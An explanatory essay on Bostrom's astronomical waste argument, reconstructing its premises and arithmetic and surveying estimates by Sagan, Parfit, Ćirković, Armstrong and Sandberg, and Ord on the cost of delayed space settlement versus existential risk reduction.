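# The astronomical waste argument for putting safety before speed

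## The argument of 2003 and the ideas it rests on

The astronomical waste argument is an argument in moral philosophy about how much it matters when people settle space, and how much it matters whether they do so at all. Nick Bostrom (2003) defended two claims in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper in the journal *Utilitas*. The first is that for every year in which nobody uses the reachable universe, an enormous number of happy lives that people could have lived there are lost. The second is that someone who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness should still give almost no weight to settling space early, and almost all of it to making sure that people settle it eventually.

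These claims seem to conflict. The paper's subtitle, *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, mentions only the cost of delay, and a reader who stopped halfway would find only a case for hurrying. The case for caution comes in the third of four sections and depends on the argument before it. Understanding how the paper gets from one to the other requires a few concepts, most of them older than the paper.

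### The vocabulary

Utilitarians judge acts by the well-being that results from them. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so an added happy life makes the world better. On this view, a world of twenty billion happy people is better than a world of ten billion equally happy people, even though the extra ten billion would have missed nothing had they never existed.

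Many people deny that never creating a happy person is a loss. They hold some form of person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only because it is better or worse for particular people. Human extinction is still bad on such a view, but only because of what it does to people who live or have lived. Bostrom gave a separate version of the argument for people who hold this view. Speed counts for much more in that version, because people alive today would have to live long enough to benefit.

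In economics, opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use that one gives up. A landlord who leaves a flat empty for a year loses a year's rent, even though nothing is spent or damaged. Bostrom opened his paper with the same picture on a larger scale, in which suns light and heat empty rooms. The waste he had in mind consists entirely of lives that never begin, so nobody suffers from it.

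The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of rescuing a thousand people, and otherwise nobody, has an expected value of a hundred rescues, twice that of rescuing fifty people for certain. A person can accept this arithmetic and still deny that one ought to take the gamble.

The term "existential risk" comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted hazards by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

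Under the second half of that definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs." He used "crunches" for cases in which human life goes on but never develops into anything more advanced, as would happen after a permanent halt to technology. "Shrieks" are advanced civilizations that realize only a small part of what was possible, and "whimpers" are those that gradually lose whatever made them valuable. So when he told utilitarians in 2003 to put safety first, he was not telling them to stop developing technology, because giving up advanced technology for good would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

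### The argument in steps

Bostrom wrote the argument as continuous prose. Laid out in steps, it has seven premises and two conclusions.

1. An advanced civilization could use the matter and energy of the reachable universe to support an enormous number of people.
2. Those resources are running down already, whether or not anyone uses them, so a later start means fewer lives in total.
3. The people of such a civilization would have lives worth living.
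4. Each additional life worth living makes the outcome better, and by no less because the person lives late or because many others are also happy.

Conclusion A: each year of delay in settling space costs an enormous amount of value.

5. An existential catastrophe might prevent settlement for good, and what people do now can change the probability of that.
6. A settled future could last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can now cause or prevent amount to years or decades.
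7. Under uncertainty, one ought to choose the act with the highest expected value.

Conclusion B is that even a slight effect on the chance that space settlement ever happens outweighs any effect on when it happens, so a total utilitarian should above all reduce existential risk.

Bostrom considered what would follow from conclusion A alone. Anything that speeds up technology, or the economic growth behind it, would bring settlement forward, and by his most cautious estimate even one second gained would mean more than ten trillion additional lives. Few charities could do as much good. A utilitarian who reasoned this way would put her money into faster progress and see every precaution that slows it as a huge loss of potential lives.

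She has left out the possibility that settlement never comes. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and *V* the value of the future if it does. The expected value of settlement is *p* × *V*. An earlier start makes *V* a little larger, because it adds a few years to a very long period. A reduction in existential risk raises *p*, which adds a share of the value of the whole period. Bostrom estimated that one percentage point of risk reduction would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He therefore simplified the utilitarian's instruction to maximize expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!"

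Conclusion A still holds alongside conclusion B, and delay is as great a loss as before. The vast number of possible lives that makes a second's delay look so terrible makes permanent failure look far worse. The advice changes only because Bostrom compares the two losses.

The comparison implies that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, as Bostrom stated explicitly. But the seven premises don't establish whether the two conflict in a given case, that is, whether going slower would raise *p*.

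### What kind of claim each premise makes

Premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 are empirical. They concern the number of stars and what engineers could one day do with them, how fast usable energy dissipates, how likely a catastrophe is and how far anyone can influence it, and how long galaxies last. Astronomers can say a good deal about some of this, but the likelihood of catastrophe and what engineers could do with the stars are much more speculative.

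The third premise, that future lives would be worth living, is only partly empirical, because it depends on both a forecast of how people (or their successors) will live and a standard for when a life is worth living. Bostrom called it a weak assumption, meaning an undemanding one. He pointed out that people commonly think even present lives are mostly worthwhile, and that a civilization able to settle a supercluster of galaxies could probably provide at least the minimal conditions for a good life.

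Premise 4 is the claim about value, and because of it the main form of the argument is addressed to total utilitarians. Bostrom thought the argument would persuade others too. He held that it still works if the utilitarian's happiness is replaced with a richer idea of a good life, which might include noble character, meaningful relationships and the appreciation of beauty. His conditions were that a person's welfare must not count for less either because many others are also doing well or because it comes later. He was willing to relax both. If diversity is part of what matters, each further billion people may add less and less of it, but the argument needs only some other significant part of value to keep growing with the number of people. The argument can also hold with some discounting of future goods.

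Premise 7 introduces a principle for deciding how to act when the outcome is uncertain. Someone could accept every other premise and reject this principle, for instance by refusing to let very small probabilities of very large gains govern a choice. Bostrom took it as part of the utilitarian outlook and did not argue for it in the paper. In a footnote, he set aside the possibility that human actions could have consequences for an infinite number of people, which creates problems for utilitarian principles.

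In premise 5, Bostrom spoke of the risk of "failure to colonize at all" and existential risk almost interchangeably. By his 2002 definitions they can differ, since a civilization might spread through the galaxy and still suffer the kind of existential catastrophe he called a "whimper". In the 2003 paper, a total utilitarian should maximize the probability that colonization eventually occurs, on the assumption in premise 3 that it will be worth having.

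### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

In Bostrom's paper, the waste is the value lost because space is settled later than it could have been. Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the value permanently lost if that future never comes about. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives several examples. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the "expected Astronomical Waste" if an asteroid made humanity extinct. Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction itself would be an astronomical waste. Gwern Branwen linked to Bostrom's paper to support a remark about the utility that human extinction would destroy.

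Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but people mostly cite the paper for conclusion B, which is about failure, so the phrase came to mean the loss from failure, which he thought mattered more. The forum entry mentions that writers could call that loss "astronomical stakes", the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015, and keep "waste" for delay.

The loss from delay grows each year, like the rent lost on an empty flat, while permanent failure is a single total loss, like losing the building. Both are enormous when measured in lives, but a decade's delay loses only a tiny share of everything the future could hold (the forum entry guesses about a billionth), while permanent failure loses nearly all of it. The sentence "astronomical waste is a reason to care about extinction" therefore fits Bostrom's conclusion but not his terminology. In the 2003 sense, "waste" is what delay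 loses, so astronomical waste by itself is a reason to hurry.

### Forerunners

The idea that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves developed in the debate over nuclear war. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) argued that a war that killed everyone would cause two losses, the untimely death of all people then alive and the cancellation of every later generation. He thought the second loss was in a sense even larger.

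A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan put a number on the future lives that human extinction would prevent. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could chill the whole planet, and biologists who assessed the work would not rule out human extinction. Some commentators held that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than the several hundred million deaths planners already expected. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, objected that this counted only the people the war would kill. By his estimate, some 500 trillion people were still to come if the population stayed level, people lived about a hundred years and humanity lasted ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. By that measure extinction was a million times worse than a war that killed "only" hundreds of millions.

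The best-known argument that human extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors comes in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a book of moral philosophy. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the largest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so if no one survived, nearly all of human history might never happen.

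Parfit noted that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost sum of happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum, would mourn the loss of future science and art and the end of progress towards a just world. Bostrom similarly tries to persuade non-utilitarians as well as utilitarians.

Parfit and Sagan were weighing what would be lost if humanity failed permanently, and their assumptions were modest. Parfit's billion years are years on Earth, and Sagan held the population constant. Neither calculation accounts for delay. That consideration came from cosmology, when Milan Ćirković (2002), an astronomer in Belgrade, imagined in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* a civilization that sees no reason to rush because it believes its universe will support life for ever. Its astronomers then discover that the expansion of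 space is accelerating, which puts distant regions permanently out of reach and sets a limit to survival, so an early start now matters. Ćirković argued that humanity was in much the same position, estimated how many possible lives are lost with each century of postponement, and warned against an "overly conservative approach to space colonization".

Ćirković had read Bostrom on existential risk but drew the opposite lesson, that risk was one more reason to hurry. He reasoned that civilizations that have not yet spread are more vulnerable to catastrophe, so late settlement must lose even more than his estimate showed. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom had already proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had also recommended differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies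 while hastening those that protect against them. *Astronomical Waste* weighs this concern about risk against the loss from delay that Ćirković had estimated.

Bostrom and Ćirković were in contact, and each thanked the other in print. *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker 2002), a notice from the editor of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, lists their papers as the first two of an online symposium in June 2002, a year before Bostrom's came out in *Utilitas*. Bostrom cited Ćirković's estimate on his opening page, but objected that it assumes someone could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He replaced it with his own count.

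## How much is lost while space stays unsettled

Bostrom wanted a cautious lower bound on the number of lives lost through delay. Ćirković's estimate could not provide one, because it counted all the lost energy as usable. Ćirković had worked from the rate at which entropy increases in the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way (roughly, the rate at which energy there becomes useless), and estimated that at least 10⁴⁶ possible lives are lost per century of delay. *Forecast for the next eon* (Ćirković 2004), a fuller version of his paper, calls the model "greatly simplified". Bostrom worked from the number of stars instead, and his figure was a hundred million times smaller.

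### Bostrom's count, line by line

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the one that contains the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Around each of them an advanced civilization could build a planet-sized computer and run it on the star's energy, at 10⁴² operations per second. He took that number from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. For the human brain he used 10¹⁷ operations per second, towards the high end of the estimates he cited, which keeps the number of minds down. He thought that simulating each mind's surroundings would add little. The rest is arithmetic:

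- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

Bostrom's result was 10³⁸ lives lost per century. The conversion from minds alive at one time to lives per century works only if each life lasts a hundred years, which he didn't state. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss per second is 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which he rounded to about 10²⁹.

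The number of lives lost is a slightly arbitrary measure because it depends on how long we assume a life lasts. If people lived for a thousand years instead of a hundred, the same delay would mean a tenth as many lives lost, each ten times as long. The years of life lost would still be 10³⁸ for each year of delay, and a total utilitarian has more reason to care about years of life than about the number of lives.

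The calculation also treats the supercluster as fully settled from the first day, although even light takes more than a hundred million years to cross it. This matters less than it seems to, because starting a second earlier makes every later arrival a second earlier too. But the earlier start adds usable time only if, as Bostrom has to assume, the stars burn out at the same time whether or not anyone is there to use them.

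In his more cautious version, he left out computers and supposed that about 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than the Earth's present population, could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and about 3 × 10¹³ lives would be lost per second, which is the basis for his figure of "over ten trillion".

### Whether simulated lives have to count

The two versions differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ only because one assumes that a star can support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the other assumes 10¹⁰ people with bodies. The larger number is a loss of lives only if simulated minds are conscious and their experiences matter as much as anyone else's. Bostrom assumed that these experiences would be indistinguishable from ordinary human ones. Someone who thinks that only living brains can be conscious will value all 10³⁸ simulated lives at zero.

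Being unsure whether simulated people count reduces the estimated loss much less than ruling them out. If you give them a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting at all, the expected loss is still 10³⁵ lives per century, a trillion times the biological figure. So for anyone who reasons by expected value, simulated lives account for most of the expected loss unless that person is almost certain that such lives are worthless.

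Bostrom's argument doesn't need that dispute settled, because the biological estimate doesn't depend on any view about machine consciousness. He said that the exact numbers didn't matter, only that they were huge, and ten trillion lives a second is huge. Doubts about simulated minds also don't favour speed over safety or the reverse. They lower the estimate of how many people each star could support, which reduces the losses from delay and from permanent failure by the same factor.

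Biological humans would make the engineering harder, though, because a computer can wait out a journey of millions of years much more easily than a human body can. So a reader who uses the biological estimate avoids one doubt but has more reason to doubt that anybody could make the trip.

### How much is within reach

Bostrom chose the Virgo Supercluster, a tiny part of what a civilization might reach, because it was enough for his point. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how many galaxies probes could reach before the expansion of space carried the rest away: 116 million for probes launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, took the speed of light itself as the limit and counted about 20 billion.

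Bostrom also produced new totals. He considered a humanity that never leaves Earth in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and one that spreads as far as it can in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Estimate | What is within reach | Possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | 10¹³ stars | 10²³ biological or 10³⁸ simulated, per century |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Earth, for another billion years | 10¹⁶ in all |
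| Bostrom, 2014 | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars | 10³⁵ biological or 10⁵⁸ simulated, in all |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 116 million to 4.1 billion galaxies | – |
| Ord | 20 billion galaxies, with 10²¹ to 10²³ stars | – |

The 2003 figures are rates of loss during delay, while the later ones are totals over the whole future. The figure of 10³⁸ is the loss from a century of delay and 10⁵⁸ is the loss from permanent failure, so the difference between them does not mean that the estimate has grown.

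The gap between 4.1 billion and 20 billion galaxies comes partly from how the spacecraft travel. The expansion of space slows a coasting spacecraft relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that spacecraft coast, so one that starts at half the speed of light ends up about four billion light-years away. Ord considered spacecraft that stop along the way and speed up again, which would travel about twice as far. He also used a more recent and higher count of galaxies.

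These totals depend heavily on speed, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A civilization limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth of the matter. But pessimistic assumptions about ships, like those about simulated minds, reduce both losses together. Ord found that a given delay loses about the same *share* of the reachable universe at any speed above 2 per cent of light's.

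### Three galaxies a year

The share of reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay is very small. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year per year, or one part in 16.5 billion. Its volume therefore shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion per year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year.

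By Ord's figures, a civilization that waited a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the wait up to a billion years, when it reaches about a fifth. After ten billion years it would be four fifths, and after some 150 billion years the civilization could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the Milky Way's immediate neighbourhood.

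Three galaxies could still hold an enormous number of lives. If there are 10²² stars, in the middle of Ord's range, and each supports Bostrom's ten billion people, three average galaxies have room for about 10²² people at a time. If those people live for a century each and their stars last ten billion years, a year of delay loses about 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's biological count for the Virgo Supercluster is 10²¹ lives a year, a billion times fewer. His estimate was therefore a lower bound, provided that settlement on this scale is possible and nobody else is out there.

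Ord was not worried by the loss because it was proportionally so small. He pointed out that a year of waiting would be worth it if it made ships faster by even one part in 5 billion. He saw no great reason to rush, even on a scale of millions of years.

All of this depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant dark energy makes the universe expand faster and faster. Measurements agree with that model to within about 10 per cent on the parameter that matters most, but Ord didn't regard the question as settled. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, the limit he describes would disappear. Waiting would then no longer put galaxies out of reach in this way, and permanent failure would mean a greater loss, since more of the universe would have been available.

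### Whether anyone could get there

Armstrong and Sandberg made the most detailed case that settling other galaxies is feasible. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and to automate any task they can do. Nature already makes small machines that copy themselves. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn grows into a large tree that runs on sunlight and makes more acorns. So they imagined a 30-gram self-copying machine, equipped with artificial intelligence, that could land on an asteroid and build whatever was needed from the rock.

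The energy to launch the probes would come from the Sun. Automated equipment on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet, and turn the material into solar collectors in orbit. Those collectors would power more mining, so the process would grow exponentially, and under the proposal's assumptions Mercury would be used up after 31 years. Fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns would then fire the probes, so each probe would need fuel only for braking. A probe with a fission engine could brake from half the speed of light and would weigh 35 tonnes at launch. With fusion, a probe could brake from 80 per cent of light speed, and with antimatter from 99 per cent.

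"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy rather than having them hop from one to the next. Two per galaxy would be enough at the lower speeds. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the paper allows forty, because a speck of dust would hit with the force of a grenade. Fusion, the option that needs the most energy, would take about six hours of the Sun's output, which explains the title. On arrival, the machines would build new launchers and spread to the stars of their galaxy.

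The energy budget is more convincing than the case that the machine could be built. Even if the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take at most 11,400 years of sunlight, a very short time on a cosmic scale. But nobody has built anything remotely like this machine, which has to work after millions or billions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that it is much easier to show that a design breaks no law of physics than to show that anyone will ever build it. They thought their assumptions about fission were the least cautious ones. Ord considered such journeys particularly difficult for humans, and expected even robotic craft to require very impressive engineering.

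Settling a single galaxy is a smaller problem, and people have argued about it for longer. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Michael Hart argued in 1975 that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Milky Way in as little as 650,000 years. William Newman and Carl Sagan replied in 1981 that a civilization could last that long only if it kept its population growth low, and that it would then expand so slowly that filling the galaxy might take longer than the galaxy has existed. Critics said this argument relied too heavily on population pressure as the motive for expansion, since moving to another star does little to relieve crowding at home.

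In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid assumptions about motives. They modelled ships with limited speed and range, included the motion of stars, and allowed that many planets may be unsuitable even when they look habitable. The galaxy still filled up readily under conservative assumptions. When they gave settlements a limited lifetime, however, some cases reached a balance in which settlements died out as fast as new ones were founded. Clusters of settled systems could then persist for a long time, surrounded by wide empty regions.

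This seems to me a better objection to Bostrom's numbers than the claim that settlement would stall, but it is also a mild one.

If people occupied a tenth of the suitable systems at any given time, the losses from delay and from permanent failure would each be a tenth of what Bostrom supposed.

If nobody can ever settle space, nothing is lost by delaying settlement, but extinction would still prevent the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom thought the Earth could support by itself.

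### Whether unused energy is wasted

The light a star radiates before anyone settles nearby is lost for good, but it accounts for very little of the star's mass. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its life. Settlers who arrive late could still use the remaining mass if they knew how to extract energy from it. Matter that spirals into a black hole, for instance, gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, roughly eighty times the share that a star radiates.

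If a civilization can use only starlight, each year of delay wastes about a ten-billionth of what a star like the Sun can provide. If it can also feed the star's matter to a black hole, the share lost each year falls to about one part in 800 billion, but permanent failure becomes about eighty times worse because the matter is lost as well as the light. Ord drew a similar conclusion about starlight lost before anyone arrives, though he warned that 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and may be impossible to use.

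Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković went much further. They argued that a civilization interested in computation should deliberately leave its energy unspent for a very long time. Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the cost of erasing information. Erasing one bit takes an energy of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant of nature. Space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as it expands. After some 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same amount of energy would then pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. A patient civilization would collect its raw materials and go dormant until the sky was cold. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it as a reason why astronomers see no aliens.

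They didn't expect anyone to obtain the full gain. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, quantum effects rather than heat would limit the machinery. Waiting 270 billion years for the universe to cool to that temperature would still multiply the computation by a few hundred million. If that is right, running 10³⁸ minds today would be a very wasteful use of fuel, and little is lost if nobody runs them for a century.

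Ćirković's co-authorship of this paper is a little surprising but compatible with his 2002 warning against being slow to settle space. Aestivation is a reason to use resources late, but a civilization still has reason to collect them early, because the expansion of space carries most of the matter away from anyone who stays at home. Sandberg and colleagues treated this as a key constraint on what a civilization could do.

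Two physicists and an economist, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), then disputed the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Sandberg had confirmed that their summary of the argument was fair. They objected that the argument works only if a computer has to dump its waste entropy into the background radiation of space. It doesn't have to, because the universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium with each other and can absorb entropy.

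Their simplest example has two bodies at different temperatures. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can clear a computer's memory by moving the disorder into the cooler body. This is reversible in principle and doesn't involve the sky, so the sky's temperature doesn't matter. The process uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory no matter when it is used. Waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up.

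I find no reply from Sandberg and colleagues that would restore the enormous bonus for waiting, and the objection looks sound on its own terms.

 

The objection does not restore Bostrom's rate of loss, however. If negentropy allows the same amount of computation whenever it is used, then storing it safely for a century loses nothing. The only loss is what escapes from matter that nobody controls, such as the light a star sends into empty space. Measured by energy, that loss is the 0.07 per cent per stellar lifetime that Sandberg and colleagues calculated. The share might be different if measured in negentropy.

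How much wasted starlight matters depends on the region. No part of the Virgo Supercluster will move out of reach for tens of billions of years, so wasted starlight accounts for nearly all the loss from a short delay there, and access to the stars' mass would cut that loss about eightyfold. Across the whole affectable universe, receding galaxies account for about two thirds of the yearly loss (two parts in ten billion) and wasted starlight for the rest (one part in ten billion), so even eliminating the waste of starlight would reduce the total by only about a third.

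### If others would use what humanity leaves

Bostrom noted in a 2003 footnote that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled parts of it first. This affects how much would be lost through permanent failure. A total utilitarian counts happy lives regardless of who lives them, so if humanity died out and others filled the same galaxies with lives as good, much of the loss would be made up.

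Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how much space a civilization could still claim if a rival had started expanding first. In his model, both spread at the same speed, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it. The younger civilization sets out when it first sees the older one, which has kept expanding during the billions of years its light took to arrive. If they start three billion light-years apart and both travel at half the speed of light, his formula leaves the younger civilization about 35 per cent of the volume it could otherwise have had. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it keeps only about 6 per cent, so faster travel favours the civilization with the head start.

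Nobody has seen a rival civilization expanding through space. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that civilizations in more than two and a half million galaxies could have reached Earth by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and apparently none did. This suggests that expanding civilizations are rare, at least nearby, but the evidence is limited because humans could hardly have evolved in a galaxy that another civilization had already taken over.

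Robin Hanson, a critic of aestivation, and his colleagues have developed a model that relies heavily on this selection effect. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands quickly and prevents others from arising in the space it occupies. If grabby civilizations are filling the universe, humanity's early appearance in cosmic history is less puzzling, because little empty space would be left to appear in later. According to an estimate in a 2025 EA Forum post, other civilizations would recover over 84 per cent of humanity's potential resources.

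On that estimate, the loss from permanent failure would be at most about a sixth of the usual figure. This reduction is substantial, but small compared with the factor of 10¹⁵ between the estimates for simulated and biological lives. It also depends on guesses about how often expanding civilizations arise, and it applies to value as well as resources only if the other civilizations would use the resources about as well. Someone who expects them to create less happiness should reduce the figure by less.

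If other civilizations are also settling space, delay would probably waste less. The galaxies that move out of humanity's reach each year are the most distant ones it could still settle. Ships would take tens of billions of years to arrive, and a closer civilization would often have got there first. Delay would also let a rival settle some of the space humanity would otherwise have taken. That would be a loss for humanity, but a total utilitarian would mind only if the rival's people had worse lives.

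## Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay

Bostrom's conclusion about safety depends on the ratio between the loss from delay and the loss from permanent failure. The number of lives at stake cancels out of that ratio, so it depends mostly on how long the future could last.

### The break-even delay

Suppose that the reachable universe stays usable for *T* years from now, that people start using it after *d* years, and that each year of use produces an amount of well-being *k*. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives to do this, then

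expected value = *p* × *k* × (*T* − *d*).

Now suppose that waiting *d* years would raise the probability of survival by Δ. Waiting and starting at once are equally good when

(*p* + Δ) × *k* × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *k* × *T*.

Since *k* appears on both sides, it cancels. The break-even delay is

*d* = Δ × *T* / (*p* + Δ),

which is very close to Δ × *T* / *p* when Δ is small.

For a cut in risk of one percentage point and a usable period of a billion years, the numerator is ten million years. The denominator can't be more than 1, so the break-even delay is at least ten million years whatever *p* is. Bostrom presumably got "over 10 million years" this way. He didn't show his working, but he had just pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years.

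Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a longer delay when that chance is lower to begin with. If the chance starts at 90 per cent, the extra point justifies a delay of 11 million years. At 50 per cent it justifies about 20 million, and at 10 per cent about 91 million. Delay loses value only if humanity survives, so someone who doubts that it will survive expects to lose less by waiting.

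The size of *k* matters when a total utilitarian compares speed or safety with another goal, such as curing a disease today, but it does not affect the choice between speed and safety.

The simple model treats *T* as a fixed period, although the usable universe shrinks gradually. By the earlier figures for receding galaxies and wasted starlight, each year of delay loses about three parts in ten billion of what humanity could use. Cutting risk by one percentage point is then worth about 33 million years of delay when *p* is close to 1, so the simple model, if anything, slightly overstates the case for speed.

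### How slight an effect

Bostrom also claimed that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its date. We can test this with the same formula, which makes a delay of *d* as bad as an added existential risk of about *p* × *d* / *T*. If *T* is a billion years and *p* is close to 1, a year's delay is as bad as an added risk of one in a billion, and a decade's delay is as bad as one in a hundred million.

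The claim is therefore false if taken literally. A precaution that causes a year's delay and removes a risk of one in ten billion loses ten times as much as it gains. But nobody can estimate existential risk to anything like nine decimal places. If a twenty-year delay cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, the gain would be worth 11 million years, about 550,000 times what the delay loses.

For a total utilitarian who accepts these numbers, the decision will almost always depend on whether going slower makes survival more or less likely, rather than on the lost years. If waiting adds even a one-in-a-million risk to survival per year, that risk matters a thousand times more than the lost year.

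The threshold depends on how long humanity would last. If it would last only a million years, which is typical for a species, a year's delay is as bad as a one-in-a-million risk. If people faced a one-in-a-thousand risk every year, they could expect to last only about a thousand years, so a year's delay would be as bad as an extra tenth of a percentage point of risk.

### Ord's trajectories

The simple model has another weakness, which is that it assumes every usable year is equally good. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, dropped that assumption. He pictured humanity's future as a curve, with time along the bottom and value per year as the height. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of an action is the area it adds or removes. His symbols are these:

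- *v₀* is the value humanity produces per year at present.
- *v_τ* is the value it produces per year at the very end.
- *v̄* is the average value per year between now and the end.
- *τ* is the number of years until the end, so the whole future is worth *v̄* × *τ*.
- *δt* is the number of years by which an action brings progress forward.
- *γ_p* is the factor by which an action multiplies the probability of surviving the risks of the near term.

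The framework applies to any view on which value can, at least roughly, be added up and each part of it belongs to a particular time. Total utilitarianism is one such view, and so are some person-affecting views. The framework doesn't apply if what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, because that average doesn't belong to any particular time.

What Ord calls an advancement moves the whole curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage *δt* years sooner. Suppose that the end date stays where it was. Humanity skips a period of length *δt* at today's level, which loses about *v₀* × *δt*, and gains a period of the same length at the final level, worth about *v_τ* × *δt*. Everything in between still happens, only earlier. The net gain is therefore

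(*v_τ* − *v₀*) × *δt*.

If the end also comes forward by *δt*, humanity still skips the years at today's level but gets nothing extra at the end. The change in value is then

−*v₀* × *δt*.

For example, if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, bringing everything forward by a year gains nine present years' worth of value in the first case and loses one in the second. These figures are approximate, but as long as value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the estimate for each of the two periods is within 5 per cent of the true value for advancements of up to a year.

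Bostrom's case is slightly different, because the stars will burn out on the same schedule even if people arrive early. Humanity's expansion happens earlier, but the long decline afterwards does not. Ord calls this a temporary advancement. The formula for its value is the same as with a fixed end date, except that the value per year at the time the advancement's effect ends replaces *v_τ*. The advancement is worth most if its effect ends when value per year is at its peak, so a temporary advancement can be worth more than a permanent one.

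None of these formulas contains *τ*. A year's advancement can be worth a great deal if humanity eventually does very well, but it is worth no more in a future of a billion years than in one of a million, unless humanity also does better in the longer future. I find this the most useful result in the framework, because a permanent shift seems like it should add value in every year to come.

Risk reduction does depend on *τ*. Its value is

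(*γ_p* − 1) × *v̄* × *τ*.

In Ord's example, near-term existential risk is 20 per cent, so the chance of survival is 80 per cent. An action that raises this chance to 81 per cent multiplies it by 81/80, or 1.0125, so the action is worth 1.25 per cent of the value of the whole future. In a future of a billion years, that is 12.5 million years of average value, which matches Δ × *T* / *p*.

Ord counted the future after an existential catastrophe as worth nothing. He pointed out that this assumption hardly affects the result, because if a tenth of the value remained, risk reduction would be worth only 10 per cent less. He also used "survival" loosely. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on the EA Forum, objects that a 20 per cent existential risk doesn't imply an 80 per cent chance of survival, because humanity can survive some existential catastrophes. The arithmetic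 still works if *p* is the probability of avoiding all existential catastrophes.

### When speed could win

Setting the two formulas side by side, an advancement with a fixed end date beats risk reduction when

(*δt* / *τ*) × (*v_τ* − *v₀*) / *v̄* > *γ_p* − 1.

If humanity spends most of its future on a high plateau, the middle fraction is close to 1. We can then compare how far progress is brought forward, as a share of the future's length, with the percentage increase in the chance of survival. In a million-year future, advancing progress by one year is about as good as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thought the improvement in survival much more achievable.

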